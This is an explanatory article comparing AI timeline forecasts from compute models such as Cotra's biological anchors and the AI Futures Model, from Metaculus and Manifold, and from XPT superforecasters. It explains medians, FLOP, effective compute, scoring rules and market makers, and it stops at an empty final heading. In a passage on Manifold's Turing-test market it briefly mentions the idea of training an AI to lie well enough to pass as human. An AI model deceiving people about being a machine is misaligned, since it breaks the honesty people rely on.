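# AI timelines from compute models, forecasting platforms and superforecasters compared

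## Three ways of putting a date on advanced AI

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability or influence, which varies by forecaster. Many forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The term has no agreed definition, so a date for AGI means little without the definition used. Others forecast an effect on the world. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, writes of transformative AI (TAI), meaning software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. There is no series of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so forecasters have used quite different methods.

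Some forecasters calculate a date with a compute model. They estimate how much computation an advanced AI system would need, project how fast chips will get cheaper, budgets will grow and algorithms will improve, and work out the year in which somebody could and would pay for that much computation. That year is called the affordability date. The best-known compute model is Cotra's biological anchors model of 2020, which estimates the requirement by analogy with brains, genomes and evolution. Forecasters still use the method. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revises a model that dates a milestone called the Automated Coder based on the computation needed to reach it. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

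Other forecasts come from open crowds. On the website Metaculus, anyone may enter a forecast and change it later, and the site combines the current entries into a "community prediction". On Manifold, users trade on outcomes, and the market price serves as the crowd's probability. Nobody selects the participants, so they may not be representative. In its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts over a thousand responses to one Metaculus question on AGI but suspects that they come from people unusually interested in AI.

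In an organised study, by contrast, researchers choose participants for their knowledge of the subject or their record of accuracy. The most relevant study here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 "superforecasters" and 89 experts.

### What a single date leaves out

Each of these dates summarizes a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% probability among the possible years, and may reserve some for "never". The median is the year by which the forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of having arrived. The lower and upper quartiles are the years by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus forecasters in December 2024 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, so their lower quartile was 2027 and their median was 2031. The mean is the average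 of all the years, each weighted by its probability.

An invented forecast shows how far these can drift apart. Suppose someone allows only five possible years for AGI:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2032 | 15% | 45% |
| 2038 | 15% | 60% |
| 2060 | 25% | 85% |
| 2110 | 15% | 100% |

The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2038, which is the median. The mean is about 2050, and the probability of AGI by 2030 is 30%. A newspaper could truthfully report that this forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance within a few years, or that the forecaster expects it around mid-century, and readers would think the two reports described conflicting opinions.

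The mean is the most sensitive of the three to late dates. If the last 15% of the probability moves from 2110 to 2300, the mean rises to about 2079, while the median stays at 2038. If that 15% moves to "never", the mean is undefined, but the median doesn't change. This is a good reason to prefer medians, but a median doesn't show how spread out a forecast is. A second forecaster who was certain that AGI would arrive between 2036 and 2040 might have the same median of 2038 and give no chance to AGI by 2030. That difference matters to anyone planning for the next four years.

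Real forecasts tend to have the same lopsided shape as the invented one. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the Automated Coder forecasts, gives one reason. Growth in computation and in the research workforce slows further into the future, so a system that doesn't arrive in the early years could arrive at almost any point in a long stretch of later ones. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Rose Hadshar wrote jointly with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" as 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. This range is also lopsided, extending 25 years before the median and 60 years after it. To get 2060, the institute asked each person for the year by which they put the odds at even, then took the median of the answers.

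People who write about timelines sometimes mix these measures up. In the 80,000 Hours review, the caption to a graph of Metaculus forecasts describes a fall in the "mean" estimate from fifty years away to five, but the text below it gives the same starting point as a median.

### FLOP and effective compute

Compute models measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform while training a neural network. Training computation is the total number of these operations over the whole run, while FLOP *per second* measures the speed of the hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "compute" can also refer to the chips themselves. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, roughly 10,000 times as much.

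But developers also learn to get more out of each operation, which a raw count doesn't capture. Effective compute includes this gain by multiplying training computation by the improvement in algorithms since some base year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They assume that algorithms for the main phase of training became three times as efficient each year for four years, or about 80 times as efficient overall. Combined with the 10,000-fold rise in FLOP, this gives a rise of about 800,000-fold in effective compute. When they include improvements made after the main phase, their estimate is closer to ten million.

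The multiplier is the uncertain part of that calculation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of language models suggest a gain of about three times a year but cannot rule out anything from two to six. Over four years, two times a year compounds to 16 and six times a year to about 1,300. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three times a year up to sixty. The estimates may differ partly because there is no single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that if some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, the measured rate depends on which baseline the researcher picks, and small and large developers will have seen different amounts of progress.

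Forecasters can hardly rely on raw FLOP alone, because it leaves out improvements in algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Over two years, effective compute would grow 225-fold, while raw FLOP would grow only 25-fold.

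### Resolution criteria

On a platform or in a tournament, somebody eventually has to rule on who was right. Resolution criteria are the written conditions for that ruling. For its "advanced AI" question, the XPT had forecasters name the year in which a single AI system, publicly known, would do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person
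- answer questions competently across diverse fields
- do well on interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

A list like this leaves less room for argument than the word "AGI", but it makes the forecast depend on the list's details. One XPT team pointed out that the question might never resolve if researchers took up some other game instead. A forecaster who thinks that likely should give a later date, but the delay would reflect researchers' choice of game rather than the systems' ability.

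The XPT also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. For this question, the organisers fixed the years and collected probabilities. The superforecasters' medians were 1% for 2030, 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100. Getting a median date from these answers requires an assumption about the years in between. A straight line from 2050 to 2100 crosses 50% in about 2077, 17 years later than the date from the same pool of people for the four tests.

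Nobody officially judges whether a compute model's forecast has come true. Cotra's definition of transformative AI (TAI) guides a modeller's choices, but people never have to agree on the day it was met.

### Superforecasters

The term comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, in which five research programmes competed to put the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions, from the price of crude oil to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* how their programme, the Good Judgment Project, won. The organisers scored forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. This rule penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens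 and 0.64 if it does not.

Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they maintained their accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. Some of the experts whom Tetlock and colleagues consulted had considered the teams a waste of effort because they thought the top scorers had probably been lucky and would soon fall back toward the average.

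Superforecasters have a measured record, which few other people with opinions about AI can show, but it covers short horizons. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. A question about 2060 looks about forty times further ahead than 300 days. Hadshar acknowledges that there is limited evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects or long-range forecasts. When 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

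### Twenty years apart on the same day

Hadshar compares the XPT forecasts, which participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, with other forecasts that stood at that date. The median community prediction on Metaculus's "strong AGI question", about the first general AI system, was 2040. Cotra, who had shortened her timelines that year, also had a median of 2040, for TAI. The XPT superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060.

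All three figures are now out of date. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, places the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The original disagreement still needs explaining, because the forecasters were informed people with access to the same published research, yet two of their dates matched exactly and the third was twenty years later. The gap can come from the wording of the questions, from the event each forecaster was dating, or from different beliefs about the world. The 2022 material includes comparisons that come close to isolating each of these causes.

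Wording alone can shift a forecast by years. Metaculus also has a "weak AGI question" with easier criteria, and on that October day its median was 2028, twelve years earlier than the strong question's, though both are nominally about AGI. Experts' answers also vary with wording. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours describes, the median respondent gave even odds that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2079. The reviewer finds this puzzling because an occupation is only a bundle of tasks.

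Apart from their wording, forecasts differ in which event they date. Enough computation may become affordable years before anyone builds a working system with it, and the system may exist for years before it changes the economy. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of the XPT superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance to world output growing by more than 15% in a single year by then. Both figures are far below the even odds by 2060 for a system that passes the four tests. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no teamwork, so its numbers deserve less weight, but most of the gap probably reflects how much these people thought would still have to happen after a machine passed the tests.

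The remaining explanation is that forecasters hold different beliefs. The XPT shows this clearly because experts and superforecasters answered the same question under the same criteria. The median date for advanced AI was 2046 both among the nine AI specialists who answered and among all 23 or 24 experts. The superforecasters' median was 14 years later. Nine people is a small sample, but neither wording nor choice of event can explain any of that difference.

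These causes can push in different directions. 80,000 Hours treats the XPT and Metaculus definitions as identical, but by Hadshar's account the XPT question included only some of the conditions in the strong AGI question and was therefore easier to satisfy. If both groups had held the same beliefs, the XPT date should have been earlier. The superforecasters' date was twenty years later, so the difference in belief was probably larger than that gap. Different definitions may also hide a disagreement between Metaculus and Cotra, since the Metaculus date of 2040 was for a system that meets a list of tests, while Cotra's was for an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

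## The case for dating AI by compute

Compute models base their forecasts on chip prices and training budgets, which people have recorded for years, because nobody can measure how far a machine is from human-level thinking. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* explains that Cotra treats computation as a key bottleneck on AI progress, so that a concrete quantity can stand in for the vaguer question of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive.

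Dating AI by compute only makes sense if more computation reliably produces better AI, which was disputed in 2020. Cotra gave an 80% chance that developers could reach transformative AI using the techniques of the day and a large but not astronomically large amount of computation. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective finds that the scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's size, its training and its performance) have mostly held, and that no new paradigm has displaced the one Cotra was extrapolating. This is probably the best evidence the modellers have, because Cotra made her forecast before it came in, when deep learning could still have stalled.

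Supporters of compute models also argue that an explicit model is easier to correct than a hunch. Cotra published a spreadsheet with her report, so anyone who doubted a number could change it and see how the date changed. Readers who entered their own values got a wide range of medians, from about 2030 to about 2055, but each could point to the exact numbers on which they disagreed with her.

### How much computation TAI would need

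In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra starts from the human brain, which by her central estimate does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. She guesses that the neural networks of 2020 were somewhat less sophisticated than brains, so a transformative one might need ten times as much computation, or 10^16 FLOP per second. Large networks of the time had a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). From that ratio, she estimates that a transformative network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

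Training such a network means running it on a great many examples. Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the network does per second of thinking at human speed. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, with α around 0.8. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how long the network has to work before it gets useful feedback. With her central values, F is about 10^16 FLOP per second and the number of examples is about 10^13, so a horizon of one second implies 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. Her full distributions, which combine the uncertainty in all the inputs, centre about ten times higher.

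H was her biggest source of uncertainty. A network that learns by predicting the next word finds out within about a second whether it was right. One that learns by attempting whole research projects might wait months. Cotra therefore split the brain-sized network into short, medium and long horizons, whose median requirements run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. She added three further hypotheses from biology and gave each a probability of describing the cheapest way to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms:

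| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after a year or more | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
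| Evolution | Computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis implies | 10% |

These probabilities are Cotra's judgements, as she acknowledges, but she gives arguments for some of them. For example, the lifetime hypothesis implies a requirement so low that somebody should already have met it. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, with about 10^23 FLOP for around a million dollars, and a company that expected large profits could easily have spent more. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of values up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability.

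At the other end, the evolution hypothesis puts the training requirement at around 10^41 FLOP. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training run involved less computation than our ancestors' brains did in one second of evolutionary history. If evolution were the right comparison, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. That was her main reason for giving only a 10% chance that even evolution's amount of computation would be too little. She thought 25% was defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

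### How much somebody could buy

Cotra then projected three trends, all of which eventually slow down in her model. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and assumed that this amount would double about every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

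A rough calculation for 2040 shows how these estimates yield a probability. By then, computation per dollar has doubled eight times, to about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and the largest budget is about $180 billion, which buys 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Algorithms have also improved about 256-fold since 2020, so the run is equivalent to about 10^33 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That would be enough for most of the range of requirements under the three hypotheses with the lowest compute requirements, which together have 35% of the probability, and for a little of the range under the medium-horizon hypothesis. The chance of TAI being affordable by 2040 is the share of the requirement distribution that falls below 10^33 FLOP, perhaps a quarter or somewhat more.

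Cotra's model estimates the probability that transformative AI (TAI) will have been developed by each year. Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts lists its estimates as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Hadshar gives the 2050 figure as about 46%. The probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, then by only about 0.6 a year until 2100. Nearly half of the remaining 22% comes from Cotra's assumption that nobody will develop TAI this century if none of the hypotheses works.

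Strictly, these probabilities are for the affordability date. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account by Holden Karnofsky, says readers can treat them roughly as probabilities of TAI itself. Cotra thought the reasons to expect TAI before the affordability date roughly cancelled out the reasons to expect it after, and rounded her median to 2050.

She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive settings, at the edges of what she found plausible. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the conservative settings gave a 2% probability by 2036, her best guess 18% and the aggressive settings 45%. The median was 2080 with the conservative settings and 2040 with the aggressive ones.

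### From growth rates to years

If effective compute grew at a constant rate, a single line of arithmetic would give the date:

years needed = log(required growth) / log(annual growth)

According to Astral Codex Ten, the compute gap in Cotra's model is about twelve orders of magnitude, and she expected 3.6-fold annual growth. At that rate, closing the gap would take 12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = 21.6 years. Counting from 2020, the training run becomes affordable in late 2041.

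The formula also shows which errors change the date most. If the requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date is only 1.8 years later at 3.6-fold annual growth. The growth rate matters more because it affects every year of the forecast. The full increase in compute takes 30 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and 17 at fivefold. *Astral Codex Ten* concludes that the argument over horizons hardly mattered, which seems a little too strong, since moving from the short horizon to the medium one multiplies the requirement by about a thousand and adds more than five years at 3.6-fold growth. But the low-compute and high-compute hypotheses largely offset each other in Cotra's average, so removing all but the middle one barely changes her result.

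Constant growth is a simplification, and it explains why the formula gives a date ten years before Cotra's median. Her spending forecast rises very steeply until 2025, then more slowly, and from the early 2040s only as fast as the economy. Starting from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, her inputs give roughly the following:

| Period | Growth in effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|
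| 2020–2025 | 7-fold | 4.2 |
| 2025–2042 | 2.5-fold | 6.6 |
| After 2042 | 1.8-fold | 0.25 a year |

By 2042, 1.2 orders of magnitude still remain, and at the slower rate they take about five years, which moves the date to 2047. Her limits on hardware and algorithms delay it further, towards 2052.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

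Her most important reason was that she came to think automating most of the work in AI research would be enough for TAI. She had previously pictured a system that could do almost any task a remote worker can, above all scientific research. Systems that automated AI research could help build such an AI scientist. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

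This changed her view of horizons too. In 2020 she had thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would require long horizons. She still hadn't seen evidence that it could be trained with little compute. But an AI programmer could do without this ability, since it would work on problems close to its training data, and there was plenty of code to train on. She therefore put more weight on short horizons, including the possibility that scaling up a language model to roughly brain size would be nearly enough. Her short-horizon hypothesis had assumed an average of about 32 seconds, compared with one second for a pure language model.

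The remaining changes were smaller. Her 2020 trends had left out the possibility that profitable AI would attract more research investment and that AI systems would do some of the research themselves. Deep learning had kept improving, on some benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting that mistake shifts the date by about two years in the simple formula, which fits its place near the bottom of her list.

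Some evidence pointed to later dates. Cotra was surprised, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that companies had not done more to commercialise language models. DeepMind's new Chinchilla scaling results also indicated that training data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. Her formula had it growing more slowly, so a brain-sized network would need more data than she had assumed. Some readers objected that discovering a more efficient way to train could not delay TAI, because researchers could still use the old one. The discovery can only cause a delay if TAI needs a network of a fixed, brain-like size. This was a fair criticism of the model, and it shows how much Cotra's method depends on the analogy with the brain.

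### Requirements without the brain, and growth with feedback

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a model that bases its compute requirement on scaling laws rather than biology. A scaling law predicts how closely a language model will match human text after a given amount of training. The closer the match, the longer a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a human's.

As an invented example, suppose each word gives an ideal judge an average of 0.01 units of evidence, on a scale where 2.2 units turn even odds into 90% confidence. The judge then needs about 220 words. If further training cuts the evidence per word by a factor of a hundred, the judge needs 22,000 words, the length of a long scientific paper. A model that can write whole papers indistinguishable from a scientist's can presumably do much of the scientist's intellectual work. The scaling law gives the compute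 needed to train such a model, with an allowance for human judges being less perceptive than ideal ones. Epoch treats this estimate as roughly an upper bound, since there may be ways to automate the same work that need less compute. Adding projections for hardware, spending and algorithms gives a median of 2036 under the default settings.

The researcher Tom Davidson kept more of Cotra's framework but changed how the inputs grow. In his takeoff model, also from 2023, AI takes over a larger share of tasks as effective compute rises, including some in chip design and AI research. The extra labour speeds up improvements in hardware and algorithms, which raises effective compute again, so growth accelerates before full automation. According to Astral Codex Ten, this brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

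Direct Approach and Davidson's model moved the date for different reasons, so their medians can't simply be treated as two pieces of evidence for an earlier date. A reader can accept either Direct Approach's judge argument or Davidson's argument that automated research would speed up progress, and still reject the other.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, whose members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had worked together on that year's scenario *AI 2027*, released the *AI Futures Model*. This compute model forecasts a series of milestones, beginning with the Automated Coder. It projects the supply of chips and researchers, and uses these to project the growth of effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which speeds up research on algorithms and so raises effective compute further, as in Davidson's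 model. The model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the project now expected smaller speedups from AI before that point.

To get a date from this, the forecaster has to say how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version used time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Forecasters project this forward until it is long enough for an Automated Coder, but it is hard to say how long that is. Kokotajlo estimated three years of human work, while Lifland estimated 125 years, as a reader pointed out in AI Futures Project's comments.

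The gap between three years and 125 years is smaller than it looks, because closing it takes only 5.4 doublings, and both men then thought a doubling took about five and a half months. At a steady pace, that comes to two and a half years, close to the difference between their medians, late 2029 and early 2032.

By the spring of 2026, both forecasters had moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. New measurements had persuaded them that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he required from three years to one after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

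The next update added two other ways of setting the requirement. One uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The method tracks the uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means no speedup. In a simple version, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, with the uplift minus one doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of roughly spring 2028 when counted from mid-2026.

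The evidence for those inputs was mixed. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, with the amount above 1 doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo thought employees probably overestimated the benefit and noted that the newest model was ahead of the company's trend. He also gave some weight to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

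In the other new method, the modellers fit a curve relating a general index of AI capability to the leading AI developer's annual revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guess how much revenue that company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much of a company's computing power serves customers, and the curve includes neither.

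Each forecaster combines the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift. AI Futures Project reports that the resulting timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate models would be, because the same person chose the inputs each time and all three methods share one projection of effective compute. The group says it avoided looking at results while choosing most of its inputs, but acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

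### The model's date and the modeller's date

A model's output can differ by years from its author's own forecast, since authors know what they left out, but people often quote the output as the forecast. For example, the timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. His own median was 2030, because he had added time for flaws he expected the model to have but hadn't found. In 2026 he thought the later date looked closer to the truth.

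In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing the scenario. His median had moved somewhat later by publication, but shifting the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The timelines model mostly explained the group's reasoning rather than determining the plot.

Modellers adjust their confidence as well as their medians. With the 2026 model, a third member of the AI Futures Project got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasts leave out delays that governments might impose.

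Epoch AI's review deals with the problem by listing models and personal judgements separately. Cotra appears on both lists, with 2052 for her 2020 model and 2040 for her 2022 view. The two categories still overlap, because she reached the later view largely by changing the model's inputs. Counting both as separate evidence therefore gives a lot of weight to one framework.

### When one guess decides the date

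Critics say that a model this complex can hide how few of its numbers matter. An early response, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, points out that her model has many more parameters than simpler extrapolations such as Ray Kurzweil's but still yields a very wide distribution. Its author was sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from the model alone. The blogger Nostalgebraist went further and said, in effect, that the model was little more than the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

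Nostalgebraist was right about the danger but picked the wrong parameter. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error in Cotra's date to her figure for algorithmic progress, which was much too low. She had written that she spent less time on this figure than on any other part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed in 2022 that Cotra had also used single values for some of her main growth rates where she should have used distributions, which made the results look more certain than they were.

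Newer models have the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. One of the 33, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Ten doublings take 50 months if each takes five months, but about 33 months if the first takes five and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

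Kokotajlo and his colleagues defend that kind of acceleration. They argue that an AI that can beat humans at tasks of any length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so the trend must reach infinity at some point. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's post disagreed. He or she argued that an AI could be superhuman at coding with a horizon of ten years, or much less, and that the trend could keep growing at a steady exponential rate long after that. The group replied that this view was reasonable and that users could enter it in the model by turning off the acceleration and lowering the required horizon.

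Modellers typically defend their approach this way. They accept that a few parameters decide the result, but say it is better to have those parameters in the open. Forecasters who rely on intuition must also be making assumptions about algorithms and automation, but nobody can look up those assumptions or replace them. When better data on algorithms and computing power became available, an analyst put them into Davidson's model, and the median moved to 2030. As *Astral Codex Ten* notes, correcting the algorithmic figure alone would have brought Cotra's forecast close to current ones.

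The defence is a better reason to repair a forecast than to trust one in advance. Someone reading Cotra's report in 2020 could not have known which number would fail, and her best guess gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones people now discuss. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten observes that she made about five changes in 2022 that shortened her timelines, and none of them was a straightforward increase in algorithmic progress. If a modeller can move the date ten years closer to current forecasts without fixing the main mistake, the model leaves a good deal of room for judgement about the date.

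The AI Futures Project has responded by changing its method. It now prefers coding uplift, partly because, it acknowledges, people strongly disagree about accelerating time horizons and that disagreement leads to vastly different dates. In the simple version of the new method, even a very pessimistic estimate of current uplift has a limited effect. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 extends the wait from 21 months to 44, or to more than seven years if the doubling time is also ten months instead of five. That range is still large, but much smaller than the earlier 21 years, which depended on a single parameter.

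## The case for open forecasting platforms and prediction markets

A crowd's forecast doesn't depend on one person's choice of parameter. On Metaculus, one user can enter the date from a compute model, another can work from benchmark scores, and a third can go by what friends at AI companies tell them. The site combines their forecasts. According to Metaculus, people bring separate information and biases, and the biases tend to cancel out unless the whole group leans the same way. The group may well lean the same way on AGI.

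Crowds can also allow for obstacles that compute models leave out. A Metaculus user who expects a war or a moratorium can enter a later date. Traders can also consider more mundane obstacles. Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the AGI clock on the site's AI page, is about passing a demanding Turing test. A trader there argued that Ray Kurzweil should lose his bet that an AI will pass a similar test by 2029, however capable AI becomes, because nobody would train an AI to lie well enough to pass it.

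Crowds can also react quickly. Cotra took two years to publish a revision, while a Metaculus user can change a forecast minutes after a company releases a model. But *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that few of the users it covers updated their forecasts, and that updating was not associated with better scores overall.

The best evidence for the platforms is their record on ordinary questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* puts the community's average penalty at 0.127, using squared errors as in the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who was 85% sure of each answer would average about 0.127. The record on AI questions is weaker, and 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at forecasting near-term political and economic events extends to something as distant and unfamiliar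 as AGI.

### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from oldest to newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median. In an example from Metaculus, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, which gives a community prediction of 60%. When the user who forecast 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%.

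On a question about a date, each user enters a probability distribution. The site averages these distributions using the same weights and reports the median of the result as the headline date. The XPT instead takes the median of individual medians, which could give a different date even for the same forecasters.

The strong AGI question has about 1,900 forecasters, but the newest 60 or so forecasts have half the total weight, and the newest 200 have about 90%. The headline date therefore mostly reflects people who recently joined or revised their forecasts.

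Metaculus scores forecasts with logarithms, which punish confident mistakes even more heavily than squared errors do. On a yes-or-no question, its Baseline score is:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the user gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why users get the highest expected score by entering the probability they believe. A user who believes the chance is 80% can expect 28 points from entering 80%, 24 from entering 70% and 21 from entering 90%. For questions about dates, the score depends on how much probability the user put near the correct date. A separate Peer score compares each user with everyone else on the question.

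Metaculus averages each score over the time the question was scheduled to be open, which it says rewards people who keep their forecasts up to date.

### How a Manifold market sets a price

Traders on Manifold use a play currency called mana. In a yes-or-no market, each Yes share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a share price of 0.30 mana corresponds to a 30% chance. Traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side, because an automated market maker always offers a price. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the market maker has since March 2022 held constant a weighted geometric mean of the numbers of Yes and No shares in its pool. If the market opens at 50%, this is equivalent to keeping the product of the two numbers constant.

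Suppose the pool contains 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, so the product is 10,000. A trader spends 50 mana on Yes. The market maker converts the mana into 50 Yes and 50 No shares, adds them to the pool, and gives the trader Yes shares until the product is 10,000 again. The pool now has 150 No shares, so it keeps 66.7 Yes shares and the trader receives 83.3. The new price is the No shares' fraction of the pool, 150 / 216.7, or 69%. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the same purchase would move the price only to 52%.

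Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* says that markets with larger pools are typically more trustworthy because one person's bet cannot easily distort them. Heavy past trading protects a market less than one might expect. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade* explains that earlier buyers and sellers have already paired off, so a new trader still has to find someone willing to trade now.

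*Play Money And Reputation Systems*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that mana, Manifold's play money, is really a reputation system, because the amount people accumulate shows how well they forecast. Reputation can give people a reason to think hard even when they bet play money. Because users can also buy mana with real money, Manifold bases reputations on trading profits, which measure skill better than the amount of mana a user holds.

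For a numeric question, Manifold can use the same machinery over a range. Another platform's guide, Seer's *Scalar Markets*, sets out the payout:

payout per share = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In a market running from 2020 to 2100, a share would pay 16/80, or 0.20, if AGI arrived in 2036. A trader who is unsure of the year should be willing to pay the average of the possible payouts, so the price corresponds to the mean year, whereas Metaculus's headline date is a median.

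### The same question on two sites

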